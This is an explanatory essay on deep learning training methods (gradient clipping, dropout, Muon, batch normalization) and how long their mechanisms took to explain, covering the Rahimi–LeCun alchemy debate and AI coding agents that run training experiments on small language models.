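With c = 1, clipping shortens a gradient of length 20 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. Razvan Pascanu, Tomas Mikolov and Yoshua Bengio popularized the method in 2012 for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at each step of a sequence. They argued that the loss of such a network has cliffs, where a single huge gradient can move the weights far away.

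This explanation has held up well. In 2019 Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues measured curvature while training a language model and found that it tended to grow with the gradient, roughly as

curvature ≤ A + B‖g‖

Suppose A and B are both 1. Where the gradient has length 99, the curvature can reach 100, so a learning rate above 0.02 may be unstable. Where the gradient has length 1, the limit is 1. A rate of 0.5 is therefore too high where the gradient is long but fine where it is short. Clipping the gradient to a maximum length of 1 fixes this, because it reduces the effective rate to about 0.005 where the gradient is long and leaves it at 0.5 where it is short.

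Adam's steps don't depend on the overall size of the gradients, so clipping can help only by treating unusual gradients differently. Take a weight whose gradient is always 1, except for one batch where it is 100. If m keeps 90 percent of its old value at each step and v keeps 99.9 percent, that batch produces a step 3.3 times the normal size. A hundred steps later, v is still so inflated that steps are only about a third of their normal size. Clipping prevents both problems, which is a plausible reason to use it, but the usual threshold of 1.0 is mostly habit. Zhao and colleagues used it in every run. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) did the same in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, with models of only 3 to 34 million parameters.

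### Dropout

Dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability p at each training step and divides the remaining outputs by 1 − p, so that the average output stays the same. After training, the network uses all its units. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 and argued that it stops units from relying too heavily on particular other units.

For a linear model, one can work out the effect exactly. Take one input x = 1 with weight w = 1, a correct answer of 1 and p = ½. Without dropout, the prediction is right and the squared error is 0. With dropout, the prediction is either 0 or 2, so the squared error is always 1. In general, dropout adds this penalty to the average squared error:

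p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

In simpler models, dropout acts like weight decay that penalizes weights with large inputs more heavily. Its effect in deep networks is more complicated because it also makes the gradients noisier. In 2020 Colin Wei, Sham Kakade and Tengyu Ma separated the penalty from the noise and showed that the two together could replace dropout in language models.

Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, so it should matter less when data are plentiful, and it is now used less in those cases. Shazeer left it out of pretraining, the long first stage on general text, and reports better results. On a reading test, the plain ReLU model gave exactly the right answer 83.2 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent for an earlier version pretrained with dropout. The two models also differed in their later training, so dropout may not account for the whole gap. Shazeer kept dropout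 at 10 percent for that later stage, which used much smaller datasets.

### Muon

Keller Jordan and colleagues developed Muon in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun, an informal contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that it improved the contest's speed record by a factor of 1.35. It also cut the record for reaching 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100. Moonshot AI then used a variant to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 also adopted Muon.

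Adam treats each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole weight matrix. Any matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix, then makes all its singular values roughly equal while keeping the directions. After scaling the matrix so that no singular value s exceeds 1, it applies this formula five times:

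s ← 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Singular values of 0.5 and 0.1 become about 0.77 and 0.71, so the weaker direction has almost as much influence as the stronger one instead of a fifth as much.

Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse offered the first explanation, and *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) sets it out in detail. Among all updates that stretch no input by more than a fixed factor, the one with equal singular values lowers the loss fastest, judging by the slope alone. The mathematics is correct, but it does not show that limiting stretch in this way is right for neural networks, or that Muon works because its updates obey this limit.

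In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) tested whether Muon needs equal singular values. Their optimizer Kaon replaces the singular values with random noise, and it trained a GPT-2-style model about as well as Muon. Exactly equal values are therefore unnecessary, at least in small models. Removing only the largest singular values improved on plain gradient descent but fell short of Muon. Shumaylov and colleagues suggest that Muon's advantage is that its best step size hardly changes during training, but they derived this in a simplified model that they found described GPT-2 poorly. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) proposes another mechanism, in which Muon's updates meet less curvature than Adam's.

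Computing Muon's update more precisely may still help a little. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, replaced Muon's approximation with an exact calculation when training a 30-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA and got a slightly lower loss. Researchers also keep adding unexplained parts. NorMuon, a popular successor, rescales the update after equalizing it, a choice that *DGA-Muon* (2026) describes as "largely heuristic".

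### How long explanations took

In the table below, the year of adoption is the year of the paper or release that brought a method into wider use. A mechanism counts as tested once someone has changed or measured the supposed cause in a real network and observed the predicted result, even if the mechanism explains only part of the method's benefit.

| Method | Adopted | First explanation | Did it survive? | Years to a tested mechanism | State in 2026 |
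|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | About 1988 | Small weights make simpler functions | Not for normalized layers | About 30 | Standard |
| Gradient clipping | 2012 | The loss has cliffs | Largely | 7 | Standard; little tested with Adam |
| Dropout | 2012 | Units stop relying on particular partners | In part | 8 | Often left out of pretraining |
| Batch normalization | 2015 | Layer inputs become steadier | No | 3 | Partly explained |
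| Residual scaling | 2016 | None | – | 10 | Competing formulas |
| Warmup | 2017 | The network changes too quickly at first | In part | 7 | Several causes, not yet separated |
| Gated layers | 2020 | None | – | None after 6 | Standard in language models |
| Muon | 2024 | Fastest descent under a limit on stretching | Disputed | None after 2 | Spreading in large models |

Several dates are judgement calls. Weight decay would get 3 years instead of 30 if the proof for linear networks counted, but that proof doesn't cover how most people use weight decay now. The count for warmup ends in 2024, when limiting the size of updates reduced the need for it. Warmup would get 9 years if the count ended with the 2026 experiment that removed the need for it in small models. Residual scaling would get 7 years if one accepted the first successful predictions of Depth-μP instead of waiting for the experiments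 on looped networks. Muon would get 2 years if one accepted the step-size account of it.

Eight hand-picked methods are too few for a meaningful average, and the two without a tested mechanism could still take decades to get one. The list also leaves out every method that people tried and abandoned.

### Changes that did not transfer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) retested those less successful ideas by rebuilding more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase at Google. They trained the resulting models with the same settings, mostly at about 220 million parameters. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions were mainly small changes such as gated layers, changes that made the model larger or slower, and changes originally developed in that codebase.

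SwiGLU passed, lowering the loss from the plain Transformer's 1.838 to 1.789. The check was not fully independent, because Shazeer was a coauthor and had used the same codebase. Fixup and ReZero, which make residual branches small at the start, did worse than the plain Transformer, with losses of 2.067 and 1.939. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, also did worse, with a loss of 1.863.

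Coding mistakes probably don't explain these failures. Narang and colleagues asked the creators of 12 methods to check the new versions, and all six who replied approved them. Poor tuning is harder to rule out. The researchers tried 25 more configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Two improved on the first attempt, but none matched the plain model.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and combinations. Six scored clearly above the baseline, six clearly below, and seven about the same. But with 19 comparisons, there is a 62 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁹) that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test even if none had any effect. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, a modified attention function called Softpick, kept a gain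 of about one percentage point.

"Do not transfer" is a slightly harsh summary of these results. All seven promising changes that finished training at the larger size beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. However, Zhao and colleagues trained that baseline only once, so one unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they are. They also did not tune each change separately, which favors designs that happen to suit the baseline's settings.

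A method could fail even when there was a plausible reason to expect it to work. Sigmoid attention drops the usual requirement that a token's attention weights add up to one, and its proponents had argued that it could help with long texts. In this test it lost 16 points, the worst result of all. Its loss was only 2.4 percent above the baseline, so checking the loss alone would not have revealed the problem.

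### Optimizer speedups under equal tuning

Wen and colleagues list ten recent optimizers whose creators claimed they train language models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. Many of these comparisons took AdamW's learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate could make AdamW up to twice as fast in a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer could therefore seem twice as fast as AdamW even if it were no faster than a tuned AdamW.

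They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care. None of the ten was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones, including Muon, shrank to about 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They also found that rankings can flip late in training, when the learning rate falls, so stopping a comparison early can give the wrong winner.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that Muon's speedup shrinks as models grow. In their experiments, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled the learning rate and weight decay with model size according to their formulas. With the wrong scaling, the speedup quickly disappeared. They explain that estimates of the speedup vary so much because loss falls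 very slowly as computation increases. A 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a difference of about 40 percent in computation, so slightly poor tuning can hide a real speedup or create a false one.

In the largest of these comparisons, Khona and colleagues trained models with 30 and 72 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in both. Muon also worked better with very large batches, which let engineers spread training over more processors. Benchmark scores were mixed. At 72 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon averaged higher than the AdamW model on coding tasks (63.5 percent against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). Muon might do better with its own tuning, because Khona and colleagues set its learning rate by matching the typical size of AdamW's updates, a shortcut that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect.

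Whether Muon beats AdamW can also depend on whether they are compared on the same amount of data or the same training time. Akhtar and colleagues gave both optimizers 23 trial configurations in small models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs when both used the same amount of data. But AdamW was ahead on language when both trained for the same time, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of its training time. That much overhead is specific to small models and unoptimized code, and Wen and colleagues put the overhead per step at under 10 percent in a good implementation.

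### What people learned first and last

In all eight cases, anyone could read the exact steps from the start. The mistake with weight decay in Adam shows that a complete description can still mislead people about what a method does, although anyone could have found that mistake in the code. Evidence that the methods worked also came early, but it was often weaker than it looked. Batch normalization's 14-fold speedup included the effects of other changes, and Muon's claimed twofold training speedup shrank when it was compared with a better-tuned rival.

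People mostly discovered the limits of these methods when the methods failed. HybridNorm worked at 1.2 billion parameters and failed at 3 billion. Khona and colleagues found that Muon trained one type of layer worse than AdamW did, so they went back to AdamW for that type. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit that pretraining losses alone would not reveal. When models were pretrained on enough text and then fine-tuned for particular tasks, those trained with AdamW did better than those trained with Muon. Larger models needed less text per parameter for AdamW to overtake Muon. The companies that adopted Muon for its faster pretraining did so before this result was available.

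In all six cases where the table gives a number of years, people other than the method's inventors did the decisive work on why it works, usually after the method was already standard. That work took many extra training runs, and researchers did it because the methods were famous. Few people would do as many runs to explain an obscure setting that adds half a point to a benchmark.

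## Must a method be explained before it is used?

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi, who worked at Google, compared machine learning to alchemy, with batch normalization as a main example. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that engineers have almost always built things before anyone could explain them. Neither side wanted people to stop using unexplained methods, but they disagreed about how much effort, and what kind, the field owed to explaining them.

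### The alchemy speech

Alchemists made many useful discoveries, but in a passage quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi pointed out that they also believed in curing diseases with leeches and turning base metals into gold. He was mainly worried about the stakes. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," he wrote, but he thought AI had become too important to society for alchemy.

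The speech included examples of training that went wrong for no apparent reason. In one, a small change in how software rounded numbers ruined a training run. Rahimi and Recht corrected this example soon afterwards in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), because a colleague had found the cause. The run used Adam, which updates its average of squared gradients by

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The new rounding turned β₂ from 0.999 into exactly 1. The gradient g then had no weight, so v stayed at its starting value of zero and the optimizer divided by zero. Adam's formula is enough to explain this ordinary software bug.

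Two other examples held up better. Users of TensorFlow, Google's software for training networks, had reported that adding the same numbers in a different order could lead gradient descent to a very different solution. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. Explaining the rounding is much easier than explaining why such a tiny difference could change where training ends.

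In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht also explained that by rigor they mostly meant better experiments, of the controlled kind that physicists run, and that they wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention". They worried about judging methods by benchmark scores because engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent or Adam can train it, so the designs that survive suit existing optimizers. A better optimizer may then fit the training data faster and still do worse on new data. Rahimi had also meant to say that batch normalization works amazingly well in practice, but he panicked on stage and left the sentence out.

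According to Live Science, Rahimi and several colleagues followed up on the complaint in 2018 by proposing that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results.

### Invention before theory

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He argued that this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on a complicated one only once it has practical importance. The history of batch normalization and warmup fits this explanation well.

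LeCun also thought the criticism was dangerous. According to him, researchers had already made the mistake of abandoning neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would converge, although in practice it usually did. He compared their work on methods with guarantees to looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. His list of such methods included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the work that had just won the award.

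This history is a good reason to tolerate unexplained methods, but it is no argument against the experiments that Rahimi and Recht wanted. In the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with LeCun that a missing theory should not hold back a useful algorithm. Jack Edmonds gave the same warning in the paper that defined polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a fast algorithm. Barak also thinks that people who want to understand a whole field, and not just solve one problem, have good reason to start with the cases they can already analyze and work outward. Much of the theory of warmup does this, with proofs for very simple networks and measurements on larger ones.

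Batch normalization was useful for three years before anyone seriously tested its explanation, so waiting for the test would have been a mistake. However, the strongest evidence against the explanation came from adding noise after normalization, an experiment that needed only a standard network and a dataset of small photographs. Ioffe and Szegedy could have run it in 2015, and so could many of their readers.

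### How a guess becomes a fact

An untested explanation does more harm once others repeat it. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that researchers often present speculation as explanation, and their first example is internal covariate shift. Ioffe and Szegedy described this loosely defined idea as if it were established fact. Another paper then called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train.

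The name caused further confusion. In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that the drift inside a network is closer to what statisticians call concept drift, in which the right answers change too.

Lipton and Steinhardt praise a paper on dropout for putting its long speculation about a parallel with sexual reproduction in a section labelled "Motivation", where readers would not mistake it for a result. They also criticize Steinhardt's own earlier claim that data with many dimensions gives attackers more room, because he made it without running any experiment to measure the effect.

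Internal covariate shift was still being used to explain batch normalization after Santurkar and colleagues published experimental evidence against it. Five years later, *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) introduced it as "a known issue for deep neural nets", while acknowledging that there was no consensus on why batch normalization works.

Zhang and colleagues accept in their textbook that the explanation seems to be wrong, but they think it is criticised more than it deserves. They consider it no worse than "thousands of similarly vague claims" published every year, and suspect that critics single it out because the method is so well known. Lipton co-wrote both the textbook and the 2018 critique, so this is hardly a defence of the explanation. If anything, the comparison makes the problem look bigger, because few of the other claims concern methods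 famous enough for anyone to test.

Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously the objection that higher standards could slow research down. Stochastic gradient descent takes noisy steps but still beats exact gradients because it can take many more of them. A field that publishes quickly and carelessly might progress faster in the same way. The breakthrough 2012 paper on ImageNet introduced several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. Its experiments were so expensive and its results so important that waiting for ablations may not have been worth it, but most checks take only a few extra days.

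They also suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. This is a useful test, but a wrong explanation can pass it. Ioffe and Szegedy relied on internal covariate shift to design a system that worked.

### What stood in for theory elsewhere

Steam engines and airplanes came before the theories that explain them, but their builders could rely on tests and experience. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, and Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. In the meantime engineers fitted safety valves and learned from boiler explosions, many of them fatal. In 1852 the US Congress required pressure tests for steamboat boilers. A boiler that survives a pressure well above its working pressure has a margin of safety, and an inspector can check this without knowing thermodynamics.

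In 1901, after published figures for lift failed to match the behaviour of their gliders, the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings. They flew in 1903, some fifteen years before Ludwig Prandtl published a usable theory of lift for real wings. The airplane supports LeCun's point that invention can come before theory, but the Wrights relied on the kind of controlled experiment that Rahimi and Recht asked for.

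Some bioethicists use the history of medicine to defend AI systems that nobody can explain. Aspirin and lithium helped patients for decades without a known mechanism, and plausible mechanisms have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of the treated people were getting cancer and dying than the untreated people.

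Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work. A good trial is therefore better evidence than an untested theory, even when nobody knows how the drug works. On this view, insisting on explanations can harm patients if it makes doctors choose a less accurate tool, and it is better to test each tool on a specific task and use it only for that task.

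Not everyone accepts this for every kind of system. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against all unexplained medical AI. That debate is about why a trained system gives a particular answer, not why a trick improves training. Still, the advice to test a method thoroughly and stay within the tested conditions applies to both.

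Trials are unusually convenient in deep learning. Researchers can train the same network twice and change only one thing, which no doctor can do with a patient, and a failed training run usually costs only money. But there is no good equivalent of the boiler test, in which success under a heavier load guarantees safety under a lighter one. Engineers usually test a method on small models and then use it to train a large one, where it can still fail, as HybridNorm did. An explanation would be most valuable for the largest training runs, because they are always beyond the range that anyone has tested.

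### What batch normalization cost its users

With batch normalization, the result for one example depends on the others in its batch, which has caused several kinds of problems for users. Wu and Johnson, at Facebook, collected many of these problems in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021). The affected models still train, so nothing warns the user that they may end up less accurate.

The running averages used after training can be out of date. If the true mean jumps from 0 to 10, an average that keeps 90 percent of its old value is at 1 after one step and only about 6.5 after ten. Wu and Johnson trained an image network with batches of 8,192 and checked it after 30 of 100 passes through the data. Its error on held-out images was 52.8 percent with running averages, but 39.4 percent when they froze the weights and recomputed the means and variances. By the end of training the two errors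 were almost equal, at 24.0 and 23.7 percent, but someone who judged the run early could have thrown away a good model. Recomputing once per pass adds only about half a percent to the computation needed for training. It is also closer to what Ioffe and Szegedy described, though most software uses running averages.

Batch normalization leads to higher error when batches are small, even if the mean and variance are recomputed. When Wu and Johnson computed them over 32 images at a time, the final error was 23.5 percent. With two images at a time, it was 35.5 percent with running averages and 32.0 percent with recomputed values. With a single value, the mean equals that value and the variance is zero, so the output is β whatever the input was.

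Batch normalization caused a subtler problem in software that analyzes surgical video. One task is to predict how soon the surgeon will use a certain instrument, given only the video so far. During training, batch normalization averages over a whole clip, so information from later frames leaks into the results for earlier ones. Rivoir, Funke and Speidel (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Batch Normalization for End-to-End Video Learning*, call this cheating, because the network can learn to use information that won't be available during a real operation.

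Many researchers in this area trained their models in two to four separate stages, or on clips of only ten frames. Both approaches reduce the trouble with batch normalization, but the researchers rarely gave that as a reason. Rivoir and colleagues trained simple networks without batch normalization in a single stage, on clips of 64 to 256 frames, and beat the previous best results on three benchmarks. They suspect that batch normalization had led researchers to adopt needlessly complicated methods without realizing why. This is hard to prove, since most earlier papers gave other reasons for their designs or none.

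Other drawbacks took longer to find. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests removing batch normalization from networks that need to withstand small disturbances to their inputs. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) reports notable privacy weaknesses across a range of networks and datasets, eleven years after the method was introduced.

The formula alone shows that examples in a batch affect each other, so most of these problems came from not working out the method's scope. Knowing why the method works would have helped mainly with fixing them. If normalization works largely by keeping values from growing with depth, engineers can look for a replacement that does this for each example separately.

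It is harder to show that the wrong explanation led to much wasted research. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) introduced a method designed to remove internal covariate shift, but the method also avoided batch statistics, which was worth doing even if the explanation was wrong.

There is better evidence that misunderstanding the source of an improvement causes waste. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues, who found that better tuning had produced a series of improvements that researchers had credited to new architectures. An almost unchanged design from 1997 performed best when it was tuned as carefully as the newer ones. Dey and colleagues saved computation by scaling residual branches by 1/L, which suggests that working without such a formula is also wasteful.

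### Intellectual debt

Some critics use the term "intellectual debt" for methods that work but that nobody can explain. The term is modelled on technical debt, programmers' name for quick fixes that save time now but make a system harder to repair later. Using unexplained methods can be sensible, and few people would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown. But critics worry about how these methods interact. Someone who doesn't know why two methods work has to test them together to learn their combined effect, and a recipe with 10 optional tricks has 1,024 possible combinations.

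Understanding each part of a system separately is not always enough to understand how the parts behave together. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each followed a simple pricing rule. The first set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second set its price at 1.27059 times the first's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent. At that rate, a $100 book passes $1.7 million after 41 rounds, and a biologist found an ordinary used book on the genetics of flies at about that price.

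Dropout and batch normalization can interact in a similar way. Suppose a unit's output has mean zero and variance 1. With dropout at p = ½, each training step either sets the output to zero or doubles it, which raises the variance to 2. A batch normalization layer placed after dropout stores this variance. After training, dropout is switched off and the variance falls back to 1, but the layer still divides by √2, so its outputs are about 30 percent too small. Wu and Johnson cite researchers who fix this by recomputing the stored variance. Dropout's scaling rule keeps the average output the same, as intended, and the change in variance causes this mismatch only when another layer stores it.

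A theory also helps people notice when something has gone wrong. An engineer whose theory predicts a certain value can investigate when a measurement differs from it, while one who knows only that a method usually raises the score has much less to check the result against. Critics of intellectual debt therefore recommend tracking where people rely on unexplained results, and looking for explanations first where failure would do the most harm.

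### The case for a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues believe that a theory is already emerging. They use two of LeCun's examples, steam engines and airplanes, to argue that the theory is worth having even when it comes late. Thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines, and aerodynamics led to better aircraft. They expect a theory of training to resemble mechanics, the part of physics that predicts how objects move under forces, and they point to five kinds of progress:

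- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep networks without nonlinear functions.
- Training becomes easier to analyze in certain limits, such as infinite width or depth. Work on such limits produced the scaling rules for residual branches.
- Some measurements follow simple laws. At the edge of stability, for example, sharpness hovers around 2/η.
- Theories of hyperparameters, such as μP, let engineers carry settings over from small networks to large ones.
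- Similar behaviour appears in very different networks and tasks.

A simple law can be useful long before anyone explains it. Kepler's laws described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. Similarly, suppose the part of a model's loss that training can still remove is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation then cuts that part of the loss by 11 percent. An engineer can plan with this number without knowing why the exponent has that value, as long as the law still holds at the planned amount of computation.

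Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training is possible despite the complexity of neural networks. They point out that physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every molecule, and say a theory of training could likewise predict overall quantities such as the loss. This argument works well for questions about averages, but it is less reassuring about a trick whose effect depends on a few extreme values, as seems to be the case with normalization in Transformers.

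Another reason for doubt is that decades of earlier theory did little to explain deep learning. Simon and colleagues say that the classical theories suited simpler models, and that neural networks perform better than those theories can guarantee. They want accurate predictions of typical behaviour, checked by experiment, rather than worst-case guarantees. This matters for warmup, where the proofs allow for far larger benefits than the experiments found.

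Simon and colleagues point out that scaling laws already help engineers decide how to spend their computing budgets, and that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They concede that theory plays little part in daily work, and practitioners might also say that they manage well enough without it. The rules for residual branches are a fair test of how far theory has come, since engineers can already use them but experts still disagree about which is right.

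Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of the cases they care about. Even if they are right, an unusual new trick could be in use for years before the theory helps explain it.

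## What have AI systems found, and can anyone say why it works?

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, told a coding agent to improve a program that trains a small language model. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run code and read the results. In two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and kept about 20 changes. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a larger model trained 11 percent faster when Karpathy applied the same changes to it. Other groups have since given agents much more computing power. People can usually say what these agents changed, and often why it helped, because most of the changes repair an oversight or combine methods that people already knew.

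### How autoresearch works

Karpathy calls the system autoresearch. A person writes a plain text file with the goal and the rules, and the agent then repeats four steps:

1. Edit the training code, which is about 630 lines of Python.
2. Train a small model for a short, fixed time.
3. Measure its loss on held-out text.
4. Keep the edit if the loss is below the best so far, and otherwise undo it.

The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits it takes to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. In one early session it fell from 0.9979 to 0.9773.

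The code came from nanochat, Karpathy's project for training a small chatbot cheaply. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that the agent worked on 12-layer networks and that its changes carried over to 24-layer ones. The changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A second round of autoresearch brought it down to 1.65 hours by 14 March, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code repositories. Together, the two rounds cut the time by 18 percent, less than the 27 percent saved just before the first round by switching to a different training dataset, which had cut it from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

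Some critics told Karpathy that this was only AutoML, the automated search over architectures and settings that Google and others had used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. But he also said that without more specific instructions the agent tends toward something like hyperparameter tuning, and he had considered naming the project "autotune".

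### Two finds that known principles explain

gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) passes on Karpathy's list of the bigger finds. One was a missing multiplier in the attention layers.

In attention, each token has a query, a list of numbers that it compares with the keys of earlier tokens. Every comparison gives a score s, and the token then takes information from the others in proportion to eˢ. Nanochat first normalizes all queries and keys to the same length, which keeps the scores from growing out of control. The score is then

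s = c · cos(q, k)

where cos(q, k) measures how well the directions of the query and the key match, and c is a constant.

Suppose a token attends to 1,000 others, one with a cosine of 0.5 and the rest with a cosine of 0. With c = 10, the matching token has a score of 5 and gets 13 percent of the attention, while the other 999 share the rest. With c = 15, its score is 7.5 and it gets 64 percent. If c is too small, attention spreads over tokens that don't matter.

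A network without this normalization can sharpen its attention by learning longer queries and keys. Normalization prevents this, and nanochat had no multiplier to compensate. Ioffe and Szegedy solved the same problem in 2015 by adding a learned scale γ after batch normalization. The reason the agent's fix works is therefore well understood, and anyone can check it by measuring how widely the attention spreads before and after the fix.

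The agent's other find was that value embeddings benefit from regularization, such as weight decay, which keeps their values small. Karpathy had applied none to them. Wang (2026), in *Nanochat*, describes value embeddings as tables with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. At every other layer, the network looks up the current token's entry and adds it to the information that attention passes along. The lookup takes almost no computation, but the tables hold about 55 percent of the model's parameters.

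A table entry gets a gradient only when its token appears. If a rare token appears a hundred times in the training text, its entry reflects those hundred contexts, including their accidental details. Weight decay pulls the entry back toward zero between appearances. A normalization layer would cancel this shrinking in many other weights, but the network adds these entries to other numbers, so a smaller entry has less influence. If this account is right, most of the gain should come from text with rare tokens.

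gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* compares these finds to what a senior engineer would notice in a code review. It also lists a third, that nanochat's banded attention, which restricts some layers to nearby tokens, was too conservative. That is ordinary tuning.

### Which of the kept changes were noise?

Karpathy published a plot of the agent's progress in an early session, labeling every change the agent kept. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that the last kept change was to the random seed, from 42 to 137. The seed determines the starting weights and other random choices, so a lucky seed can lower the loss of one run without improving the training method.

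An agent wrote the report on a later session, posted it on Karpathy's behalf, and described such findings as "fragile." In that session, seed 137 no longer helped, and neither did a warmup lasting 5 percent of training, which had looked useful before.

A search like this will keep some useless changes even if it follows its rules perfectly. Suppose none of 700 edits has any real effect and each score varies randomly around the same average. The agent keeps an edit whenever its score beats the best one so far. The first edit has a 1/2 chance of being kept, since it only has to beat the starting score. The second has a 1/3 chance, the third 1/4, and so on down to 1/701 for the last. These chances add up to about 6.1, so the agent would keep about six useless edits on average. The best score would also look about three standard deviations better than the starting score.

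This calculation does not mean that six of Karpathy's 20 changes were worthless, because real improvements lower the threshold for what counts as noise. The 11 percent speedup is good evidence that the changes help as a set, because it comes from a larger model that the agent had not used to select them. It doesn't show which changes are responsible. Finding that out would require removing them one at a time and repeating each run with several seeds.

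### AI entries in a speed contest

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, has a longer record in which people and agents compete under the same rules. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time to train a small language model from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person:

- Hiverge made training across several processors more efficient and adjusted the gates on connections that skip layers.
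- Locus merged parts of the loss calculation into one program for the graphics processor.
- Aster improved how such a program reads and writes memory.
- Station raised the lowest value of the learning rate and started training on shorter sequences.

Station also found that the compiled code ignored a setting for attention window size, a bug people had missed for months.

In April 2026 a researcher used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help sort all 77 records by how original they were. Muon was rated a breakthrough. All four AI entries were rated shallow or moderate, and classed as imported from elsewhere or adapted from existing work. These ratings are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Shallow and moderate changes produced most of the contest's progress, about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. Only a third of the records since January 2025 introduced an original idea, so four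 randomly chosen recent records would all lack one about 20 percent of the time (0.67⁴).

The researcher also cautioned that nobody outside the four teams knows how many attempts failed, how much computing power the teams used or how closely people directed the work. The researcher added that the models' training data may have included the winning ideas, and that a change that speeds up a model with 124 million parameters may not speed up one a thousand times larger.

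Most of these entries are easy to explain. A program that does the same calculation with fewer memory accesses runs faster without changing what the network learns. But Station's changes to the learning rate and sequence length do affect what the network learns, so they raise the same questions as the human tricks they resemble.

### Longer searches for better optimizers

Another track of the same contest fixes the model and data and counts the training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28. Contestants may change only the optimizer, schedules, starting weights and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents, based on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, carried out about 10,000 runs on this track in two weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, ahead of the human record of 2,990.

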